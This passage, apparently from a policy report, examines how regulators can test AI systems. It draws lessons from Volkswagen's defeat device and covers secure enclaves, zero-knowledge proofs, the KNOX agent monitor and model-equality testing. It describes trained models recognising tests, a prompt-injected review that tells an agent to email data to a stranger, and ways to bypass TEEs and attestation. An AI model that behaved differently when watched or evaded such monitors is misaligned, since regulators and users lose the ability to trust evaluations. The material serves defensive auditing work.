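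CurveDiff can also miss other designs. The team searched by hand to find what it considers a defeat device in the Fiat 500X, one that used a timer instead of curves. The engine computer cleaned the NOx trap less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and standard tests take about that long or less. Fiat Chrysler had said in 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A timer does not detect a test as Volkswagen's curves did, but it can have much the same effect on the result.

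Later investigators used this kind of analysis in court cases. Domke and Burger, one of whom had worked with Contag, describe reverse-engineering the software of dozens of engine computers. Much of the suspicious logic they found was later ruled a defeat device in court.

### Unannounced tests and disclosure

After the scandal, the EPA kept its standard tests and added less predictable ones. In a letter, EPA (2015) told carmakers to expect extra tests under any driving conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. The letter relied on existing regulations, so the agency already had the authority to run such tests on Volkswagen before the scandal. California announced similar testing across manufacturers, according to CARB.

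Keeping the standard test is sensible because results remain comparable between cars and from year to year. The extra tests can be simple. ICCT (2019) lists laboratory variations such as a colder room, a warm engine at the start, a different rest period beforehand, and another urban driving schedule. If a small change like these sharply increases emissions, the carmaker needs to explain why.

Before selling a model in the United States, a carmaker had to describe and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any feature that uses readings such as speed or temperature to adjust the emission controls. The U.S. Department of Justice explains this duty in its plea agreement with IAV, an engineering company half-owned by Volkswagen. Volkswagen left the defeat device out of its applications. A disclosure rule will not stop a company that is willing to lie, but it makes the lie easier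 to punish, because a car with an undisclosed feature is not covered by its approval. The EU introduced a similar duty only in 2016.

European regulators also faced a dispute over what the law allowed. ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) found the American and European definitions of a defeat device nearly identical, yet Volkswagen and other carmakers argued that software illegal in the United States was lawful in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice later narrowed the exceptions. According to ICCT, it ruled that preventing the engine from clogging or ageing does not justify a defeat device, and added in July 2022 that nothing can justify one that operates for most of the year in normal driving. ICCT concludes that many emissions-control strategies in diesel cars already on the road are therefore illegal.

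### Europe moves the test onto the road

The EU was already preparing on-road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars and found that NOx emissions averaged about seven times the latest European limit. The on-road tests, called Real Driving Emissions, became binding for new models in September 2017. Testers drive a car fitted with portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes on public town, country and motorway roads. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so software can't match it to a fixed speed curve.

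The rules let a car exceed the laboratory limit by a set factor, partly because portable instruments are less accurate. For diesels the NOx limit is 80 mg/km:

| Start date for new models | Permitted factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The first factor was much larger than measurement error could justify and was a concession to give carmakers time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it and won in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the factor was reasonable.

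The permitted gap has therefore fallen from 110% to 10% of the limit. The average gap measured in 2014 was about 600%, though that figure comes from 15 cars and isn't quite comparable with the other two, which are legal maximums. The improvement is real, because independent measurements have generally found much lower NOx from diesels approved under the on-road rules. But the rules restrict the temperature, altitude and driving style of a valid trip, so passing is weaker evidence of what a car emits on a steep road on a freezing day. Older cars also still emit as much as before unless someone repairs them.

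Regulators now also check more cars after sale. Since September 2020, EU countries have had to test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. In the United States, Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

A large gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove that a carmaker used a device like Volkswagen's to recognise the test. After the scandal, the UK government's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* tested other makers' diesels in the laboratory, on a track and on the road. It found no other manufacturer using Volkswagen's kind of test recognition, although on the road many cars emitted several times the laboratory limit. Some carmakers had designed emission controls that worked best at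 the temperatures used in the laboratory, and said this was necessary to protect the engine.

### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) treated the Volkswagen case as a lesson for regulating algorithms. The easiest part of the EPA's approach to copy is its mix of fixed and unannounced tests. A regulator could rerun the same 1,000 marketplace searches every year to measure changes, and add searches the company has never seen. The EPA tells carmakers the range of conditions to expect but not the test itself, which is a reasonable compromise with companies that may complain that secret tests are unfair.

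Outside measurement of the product in use is just as important. West Virginia University could put instruments in a Volkswagen and drive it without the company's permission. Researchers can similarly send the same inputs to an AI company's public service and to the version in a regulator's sandbox, then compare the answers. Personalisation or chance may explain small differences, but a large, consistent difference would give the regulator good reason to demand the logs.

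Investigators also need to test the provider's explanations. If a provider blames a discrepancy on heavy traffic, for example, they can rerun the system under heavy and light traffic. CARB made progress when it designed a test whose result Volkswagen's explanations could not account for.

A hosted AI system is much easier to change than a car. Volkswagen could alter its cars with a software update, but researchers still found dated copies of the software in the cars and on the repair website years later. An AI company can replace a model on its own servers within minutes of a test, and its customers have no copy of the old one. The company may be able to recognise a test from the regulator's account or network address alone, whatever the test contains. Models with downloadable weights are closer to cars because anyone can keep a copy and test it, but the company may still run a different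 version for its own customers.

Investigators of AI systems may also lack evidence as clear as the curves in Volkswagen's software. Engineers wrote that software's test recognition as a separate block of logic, which had to store recognisable test schedules to work. Some trained models recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to, so a search of the source code would not reveal this.

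Emissions regulators also had an unusually simple quantity to measure. NOx has a legal limit in grams per kilometre, and instruments can measure it in the laboratory and on the road. A regulator of a chatbot or ranking model first has to decide which behaviour to measure and how much it may differ between test and use. These decisions are better made before the test, because a company that has just failed will have good reason to argue for allowing a larger difference.

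## How can outsiders run a system without exposing its secrets?

An official laboratory can test a car's emissions without learning how to build the car, but a regulator that runs an AI system may end up holding the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without having paid to develop it. Fear of leaks helped defeat an American plan to give regulators access to trading firms' source code. The company could also misuse the regulator's test questions, so both the model and the questions need protection.

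### Five secrets and who could misuse them

| What needs protecting | Who could misuse it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A rival, a criminal group or a foreign government | Run the model for free and without its safeguards |
| Source code | A rival or a hacker | Copy the company's techniques or look for security flaws |
| Users' personal data | A blackmailer, a curious investigator or another government agency | Expose or pursue people for what they searched for or told a chatbot |
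| Test questions | The company under test | Train the model on them, or correct only those cases |
| Dangerous findings | Criminals | Repeat a jailbreak or an attack before the company has fixed the problem |

A company that logs what people send to its model may accidentally include test questions in the next version's training data, which would spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

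Some of these secrets also conflict. An investigator who finds a new jailbreak should normally tell the company quickly so that it can fix the problem, but doing so will reveal part of the test.

### Confidentiality under the AI Act

*Article 78* of the AI Act requires everyone who helps enforce the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets such as source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once it has served its purpose.

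Deleting evidence early could make it impossible for another expert to repeat a disputed test. An authority could reasonably keep the evidence until any appeal has ended, because the case still requires it. For model weights, the authority might keep only a hash (a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and ask the company to store the file itself.

Article 78 also protects the effectiveness of inspections and audits, which gives authorities a basis for keeping test questions secret. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop systems for their own high-risk uses, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

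*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes an arrangement in which more sensitive information goes to smaller audiences under confidentiality. This works only if companies are honest about what is sensitive. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming basic functions as trade secrets. For example, a marketplace might have a good case for hiding the exact formula of its ranking model, but a much weaker one for hiding that the model uses an ownership flag.

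Article 3(2) of the European Commission's 2026 Regulation requires the Commission to assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them to evaluate a general-purpose model, and allows it to end the appointment if they fail to protect confidential information. It also requires the experts to comply with the European Union's *Article 339* (2016), a treaty rule on professional secrecy that still binds officials after they leave the job.

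### Who can read the Commission's file

A company that receives the Commission's preliminary findings needs to see the evidence, but the file may contain the secrets of its rivals, customers or outside evaluators. Article 8 of the Regulation therefore creates two levels of access.

The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A small number of lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can normally read the whole file unredacted. The company must give the Commission their names in advance. These advisers cannot show the documents to the company or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings. An adviser who takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

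This protects rivals, but it may weaken the defence because the engineers who know the system best may be unable to see the evidence their company's advisers consider most important. Advisers have only one week after receiving access to ask for a version they can share with the company, or for permission to add more advisers. A technical expert may need longer to find a log entry that an engineer should explain.

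Article 9 discourages excessive claims of secrecy. The Commission can make the owner of a document justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the owner does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the owner has one week to object, and the Commission must then issue a reasoned decision before it can disclose anything.

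The Regulation has no rule on what happens to test questions. The company's right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, which might include unused questions, but the Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. In a similar American dispute, authors who sued OpenAI over copyright filed examples of ChatGPT summarising their books, and OpenAI asked for every prompt they had tried, including those that did not support their claims. According to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the court protected the testing as lawyers' work product.

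A regulator should disclose more than those authors had to. If it reports that a model gave harmful answers in 40 of 2,000 tests, the company needs the 40 cases and enough information about the other 1,960 to check the rate. The regulator could show all 2,000 tests to the company's outside experts and write new questions for the next test.

### A locked room in San Francisco

Legal duties mostly work by threatening punishment after a leak, but punishment does little to help a company whose model weights are already on the internet. A company may therefore insist that outsiders inspect its material on the company's premises.

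In the authors' case against OpenAI, for example, their representatives could view the company's training data at its San Francisco headquarters, Futurism reports. A court adopted a protocol that both sides had agreed on, which said the inspection would take place in a secure room on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024)). TechStory adds that visitors had to sign non-disclosure agreements and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes on a computer in the room but could not copy training data into them. At the end of each day, OpenAI's staff supervised the transfer of the notes to another device.

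Such a room makes it hard to steal a large file, and its conditions are probably tolerable for someone reading data. Someone rerunning an AI agent hundreds of times would also need powerful hardware, testing software and a way to take the results home. The company's staff might learn a good deal by watching which tests the visitors run. The Commission can order a company to switch off logging, but it would also need a room where the staff cannot see the screen.

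Courts can control who sees the material with a protective order, which sets rules for evidence that one side must hand over. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) reproduces an order with three levels of protection: confidential, for lawyers only, and source code. The order also binds experts and consultants. The choice of experts can cause a dispute, as when OpenAI objected to a computer scientist advising several newspapers because he worked for another AI company. The judge let him see OpenAI's documents because OpenAI had not shown that his company was a meaningful competitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025).

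### Running a test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, reduces the need to rely on promises. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The company can put its model in the TEE and the regulator can add its questions, without either seeing the other's material. Based on the description by Trask and colleagues, a test could work as follows:

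1. The company and the regulator agree on the software that will run and on what it may release. Each works out what the software's hashes should be.
2. One of them starts the TEE, perhaps on a rented cloud server. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything in the TEE's memory.
3. As the software loads, each layer records the hash of the next one. The TEE also creates a public key for receiving encrypted messages and a private key that stays inside.
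4. The regulator and the company each request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it has loaded. It includes the hashes, the public key and a random number chosen by whoever made the request, which proves that the statement is new.
5. Both sides check the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compare the hashes with the ones they expected. If anything differs, they send nothing.
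6. The company sends the weights and the regulator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the TEE can read them.
7. Once both sides have approved the test code, the TEE loads the model, runs the questions and releases the agreed results. It can sign them with a key that the attestation covers, so that others can check where they came from.
8. The TEE shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key.

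The company may also want to hide parts of the code that runs its model. The regulator would then worry that the hidden code could send the regulator's questions to the company. One solution is to restrict hidden code to an approved list of operations, such as adding and multiplying numbers, that cannot send data out of the TEE.

### From five rows of data to Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for sharing sensitive data, tried this approach with Anthropic and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used public substitutes for their secrets, replacing Anthropic's model with GPT-2, an old open model, and AISI's test questions with five rows from a biology dataset.

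OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. The outside researcher could see the model's design, which a company with a secret design might not accept. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

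OpenMined and Google let outsiders do this in 2026. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that neither tester could see the weights and that Google could not see the questions.

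The setup protected Google better than it protected the testers. Google owned the model and ran both the cloud service and the service that signed and verified the attestation. Its engineers also could not rewrite all of the model's proprietary code to use approved operations, so nobody outside Google could inspect everything that ran alongside the secret questions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. There is no sign that Google misused its position, but a regulator investigating a less cooperative company should use another cloud provider and verify the attestation for itself.

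Secrecy from the company also has a drawback. Google could not see Gemini's answers to the MLCommons questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. If Gemini gave a dangerous answer, Google could not fix the problem until the testers reported it.

### KNOX records what an agent tries to do

The Gemini pilots tested answers to questions, but investigating an AI agent requires a reliable record of its tool use. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype, published in October, that produces such a record inside a TEE. The prototype runs on an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's TEE technology, and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip with similar protection. The paper calls it a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no legal scheme.

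Suppose a user asks an agent to collect product reviews, summarise them and email the summary to a colleague. KNOX handles the request in three stages.

A planning model reads the request before the agent sees any outside text, then writes a policy manifest. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, the operating system access those tools need, the laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping, such as a time limit.

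The monitor compares each proposed tool call with the manifest before the agent can use the tool. If a malicious review contains an instruction to email the data to a stranger, the address will not match the manifest, and the monitor will block the call. A separate language model assesses whether sending personal data would break the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) or HIPAA (the American health privacy law).

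**Execution record.** KNOX adds every proposed call, check and decision to a chain of hashes:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

H is the hash function, mᵢ is the hash of entry number i, and ‖ means joining the values. Each value depends on the one before it, so deleting or changing the third entry changes every later value, including the last. The TEE signs the last value, which several regulators can use to check the whole record independently. The record includes a hash of the weights but not the weights themselves.

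In the experiments, KNOX blocked every unauthorised tool call. The language model that applied the privacy laws was less reliable:

| Model running the agent | Illegal disclosures blocked | Legal disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, while the agents' tasks took from a few seconds to several minutes. This figure excludes the overhead of using a TEE itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

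The experiments did not closely reproduce a real investigation. All the models were small and had openly available weights, so there was no proprietary model to protect. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder responses. The hardware attestation also does not directly prove that KNOX installed its limits on operating-system access, although those limits stopped some actions that the monitor could not detect.

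KNOX may also be too strict for long tasks. Because an agent's next command often depends on the last result, a planner cannot list every command in advance. Once the monitor blocks an action, nobody learns what the agent would have done next. For rerunning something like the July incident, it would be better if the monitor recorded forbidden actions and let them continue in a simulated environment with no internet access.

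### Hardware can fail too

KNOX's security claims exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. This is a serious gap if the company under investigation owns the machine. Researchers have already extracted secrets from TEEs by placing a device between the processor and its memory. A regulator could keep the machine in its own building, but then the company would have to trust the regulator not to attack it. A neutral data centre with guards and cameras seems a better compromise.

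Mistakes in the surrounding software can also defeat the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that Meta commissioned of its system for processing private messages with AI in TEEs. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have used them to bypass the privacy guarantees. The report describes fixes, but the audit shows that a regulator should not treat the use of a TEE as proof of security.

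Both sides also have to trust the chip maker, whose lowest layers of software are closed. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem. This problem matters most if a government fears that the chip maker's home country has secret access.

Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would need at least 25 such chips. Trask and colleagues say that testing the largest models will require groups of protected computers with encrypted connections between them.

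### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. The company first publishes a commitment, c, which works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the weights, W, without showing them. For an input x and an output y, the company then proves that it knows weights W and a random number r for which:

commit(W, r) = c and f(W, x) = y

The first equation means that these are the weights in the envelope, and the second means that the model f produces the output y when it uses them. The regulator can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing W. The result relies on mathematics rather than on a chip maker, so physically attacking its own server would not help the company fake an answer.

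The main disadvantage is that proofs take a lot of computing time. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which could produce a proof for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 proofs would take about ten days on one machine. Methods have improved since, but producing a proof still takes far more computing than running the model. For now, the technique suits a small credit-scoring or ranking model much better than an agent that works for a day.

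In the basic form of this method, the company also sees every question, because it has to run the model to make the proof. A regulator that wants to reuse secret questions would still need a TEE. The proof also normally replaces the model's usual calculations with whole-number arithmetic, and the rounding can slightly change the output.

### Hiding the weights can prevent deeper tests

TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs work best when the investigator knows in advance what to run, but white-box tests are often more exploratory. An investigator may notice an odd pattern in a model's internal state, change part of that state, and choose the next experiment based on what happens.

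Outsiders can do this in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but the company has to approve each new piece of code in case it copies the weights. If every approval took as long as the 28-minute pilot, 100 follow-up experiments would take about 47 hours. The company would also learn from the code what the investigator suspects. Both sides could save time by approving a set of tools beforehand, such as one that reads the model's internal state at a chosen point and another that fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model.

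They would still have to limit what those tools release, because even ordinary perturbations can reveal secrets. Suppose a ranking model scores each product by multiplying each of 20 inputs by its own weight and adding the results to a fixed number. An investigator who can see the score could set every input to zero, then set one input at a time to 1, and would know the entire formula after 21 runs. Large language models are much harder to copy, but in 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20.

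A company can reduce the risk of exposing its secrets by releasing rankings instead of exact scores, or averages instead of individual results, but each restriction makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. Averages might show that a lender's model treats two groups differently while hiding the individual applications that would explain why.

One sensible approach is to use a trusted execution environment (TEE) for routine tests with secret questions and reserve direct access for serious investigations. In those investigations, a few experts could work on the company's premises with the same tools as its researchers, under the Commission's confidentiality rules. The company would have to trust them more, but the experts could follow up an unexpected result within minutes.

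### Replacing users' data with synthetic records

Users have not agreed to let an investigator read their searches, loan applications or conversations. In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not explained how this put users' privacy at risk under the case's protective order. Removing names and account numbers helps, but a person who tells a chatbot about a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may still be easy to identify.

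Synthetic data offers more protection. A program learns patterns from real records and generates invented ones, such as records of loan applicants with realistic combinations of age, income and debt. The investigator can perturb these without handling a real person's file. Using synthetic data may make the test less accurate. It also doesn't guarantee privacy, because the program can memorise an unusual customer's details and reproduce them almost exactly.

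Differential privacy can limit this risk by adding carefully measured random noise while the generator learns. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any possible result:

P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, which tends to obscure small groups first. With ε = 1, including a person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Google used this value for one step in its analysis of how people use generative AI, according to slides published by USENIX.

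An investigator can use synthetic data for one part of a test and real data for another. In the 2024 pilot, researchers wrote and debugged their code on completely invented versions of the model and the dataset. A regulator could do the same with synthetic customers, then run the finished test on real records inside a TEE and release only the totals. It should withhold totals for very small groups, because a total for one customer reveals that customer's data.

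## How can investigators check that they are testing the system in use?

A company can give the regulator a different version of a model from the one its customers use, either deliberately or by mistake, for example because someone copied an old settings file. The test results would then be for the wrong system, even if the company had loaded the model into a secure sandbox and answered every question about it.

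Whether investigators are testing the system in use is a separate question from whether the sandbox is realistic. They may run the right version in an unrealistic sandbox, or last month's model in a realistic one. Making the simulated customers more realistic would not fix the second problem.

### Uber, a leaderboard and an election study

The ride-hailing company Uber showed some officials a fake version of its app. Its Greyball software identified regulators who posed as riders to collect evidence against it, according to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool*. Their rides were cancelled or never came. Firstpost's *Uber confirms it used secret tool 'Greyball' for years to deceive authorities* (2017) reports that Uber admitted using the tool. Days later, the company banned its use against local regulators. An inspector who opens an ordinary account therefore has to consider whether the company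 can identify them.

A developer may also openly test a different version from the one it releases. When Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited the score to "an experimental chat version". LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons, which showed that this version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

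LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it was experimenting with many versions. It adds that the leaderboard did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

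A different problem arises when the system changes during the test, as Facebook's did in a study of the 2020 US election. Researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking algorithm. Those with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content. But from around the start of November, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to the normal feed to make untrustworthy election news less visible, according to University College Dublin (UCD).

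Meta said it had been forthcoming about these measures. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. The researchers responded in a letter to *Science*, which had published the study. Their comparison can still be valid for the weeks it covered, but it is weaker evidence about the algorithm people used before and after the election. A dated list of changes in the paper would have let readers judge this.

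### Huawei's source code and the software in British networks

British inspectors spent years trying to check that the equipment they tested from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, matched the equipment in use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury examined products used in the UK's networks. Huawei owned the centre, and an oversight board reported on its work to the UK's National Security Adviser (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). The centre's security-cleared staff reportedly had full access to Huawei's source code (Gilmore, 2020, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*). Few outside evaluators of AI have had comparable access.

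But network equipment runs binaries, the machine code that a compiler produces from source code. The oversight board reported that it could not confirm that the binaries in the equipment came from the source code its inspectors had read. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* describes the risk that Huawei could supply clean code for review and install something else. The board did not report that Huawei had done so. Its 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not blame Chinese state interference, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019).

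The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often fail this test for dull reasons. A compiler may insert the date or the name of a folder, or process files in a different order. Once engineers have removed these differences, an inspector can do the following:

1. Obtain the source code and a complete list of the build tools and their settings.
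2. Compile the code on an independent computer.
3. Copy the binary from a piece of equipment in the network.
4. Compare the two files.

If a build of the code that the inspector read matches the product in use, the match links that code to the product, as long as the build tools are trustworthy. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a single date left in the build would cause one.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country, and wanted HCSEC to match them routinely to the installed binaries, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Huawei partly met this goal. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that progress on matching binaries during 2020 had met expectations, but that HCSEC's work still showed no overall improvement in software quality. By then the government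 had banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks.

An AI investigator's task is easier in one respect, because the investigator can test the file of weights directly and doesn't need to repeat the training to check the model's identity. The investigator then only needs to know whether customers get answers from the same file. Reproducible builds still matter for the ordinary software around the model, such as filters and the code that chooses which model answers a request.

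### Fingerprints of stored versions

The simplest check uses hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. On the day of a release, the company would hash the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and send the hashes to the regulator. An investigator who later receives a copy of the system can compute its hashes and compare them with the ones the company sent.

Two different files almost never have the same hash, so a false match is not a practical concern. False alarms are more likely, because saving the same weights in another number format changes the hash. The company should therefore register every format it uses.

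A hash of the weights alone would also miss many important changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents that year in which X's chatbot Grok reached users with a modified system prompt. X's sister company xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The biggest limitation is that a hash identifies a stored file but does not show which file the company is using to serve customers.

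### Attestation of the machine that answers

Investigators can also check a running machine through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its software. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider this the most robust defence against undisclosed substitution. They measured how much it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first piece of an answer took 16% longer to arrive, but the machine's total output fell by less than 3%.

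Attestation has no statistical error rate. Its reliability depends on the hardware's security and on knowing what the hashes stand for, which reproducible builds help establish. It also covers only the machines that provide it. A company may serve customers from thousands of machines, and even a perfect attestation from the regulator's machine does not verify the others.

A regulator could deal with this by sending requests as an ordinary customer and later asking for the attestations behind the answers. If 5% of requests went to an unapproved version, the chance of 100 randomly timed requests all missing it would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Each answer would need a signature from the machine that produced it. Otherwise, the company could attach one machine's attestation to another machine's answer.

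TOPLOC is a lighter method that needs no special hardware. The provider stores compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it answers, and a verifier with the weights repeats the calculations. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), TOPLOC can detect changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision while tolerating ordinary rounding differences. The method needs the provider's cooperation, which a customer can only request, but a regulator may be able to order.

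### Comparing the answers from two endpoints

Without the company's cooperation, an investigator has to identify the model from its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a customer asks for a model by name and gets text back, with no proof of which model wrote it. Asking the model about itself is not much use, because Cai and colleagues found that models gave correct details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

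Investigators have to compare outputs statistically rather than look for identical text. In 100 prompts with the usual randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same output from a commercial service as from their own copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test. Their main version works as follows:

1. Take 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and ask the model to continue each one.
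2. Collect an average of ten continuations per passage, of up to 50 tokens each, from both the reference copy and the endpoint.
3. For each pair of continuations of the same passage, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sources, D, from the average counts.
5. Repeat the calculation 1,000 times with both sets of continuations drawn from the reference copy, and see how often chance alone gives a distance as large as D.

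If P is the reference and Q the endpoint, and S is the average number of matching positions, then before rescaling:

D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q)

Suppose two answers from the regulator's sandbox match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the public endpoint, but a sandbox answer and an endpoint answer match at only 14. Then D = 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If the sandbox and the endpoint ran the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about 20 and D would be close to zero.

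The test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case, with false alarms limited to 5%. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

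The test is unlikely to detect very small differences in precision or cases where only a small share of answers comes from another version. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer test that tries to estimate that share. Cai and colleagues point out that different serving software can produce a large distance between two copies of the same model, so a flagged endpoint does not prove dishonesty.

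*From Models to Services* explains that customers of a closed model have no reference weights, so they can only compare the endpoint's current answers with its past ones. A regulator with a sandbox copy can compare that copy directly with the public endpoint, which makes the method much more useful to regulators than to the customers researchers designed it for.

### How an honest company can fail the test

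A provider may legitimately change a system prompt or switch off a model's reasoning without changing the model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that such changes can make the usual tests give wrong results. When an honest coding service switched reasoning off, model equality testing and two other methods rejected it every time.

Lu and colleagues compared their own measurements against a single reference configuration and found that quadrupling the amount of testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. This makes sense because the configurations really did differ, and a larger test was more likely to detect the difference.

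One method is to list every configuration the provider may use, typically six to nine, and collect reference answers for each. The test rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration on the list explains all the evidence. For one model, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4% of audits in which the provider was honest. Across 18 experimental settings, the method caught 97% of substitutes on average, with false accusations at 1%. It was weaker against models that blended the claimed model with a close relative.

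A regulator could ask a company for such a list before testing. The company would have an incentive to include many configurations, because almost any behaviour will match one of them if the list is long enough. The regulator should ask how many customers use each one. It also needs reference answers from a source it trusts. For closed models, the method Lu and colleagues propose takes these answers from the developer's own service, which would be circular if the developer were under investigation.

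### Watching for changes after the test

Even if the tested system exactly matches the one in use, it can be out of date within days. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored endpoints for changes cheaply by using log probabilities, which some services return and which indicate how likely each token was under the model. They sent the letter "x" every hour and compared the log probabilities for the first token of the reply from day to day.

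In a benchmark of small changes, the method scored 0.915 and model equality testing scored 0.670, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with the method, compared with $146 with model equality testing. Over more than four months, the researchers flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

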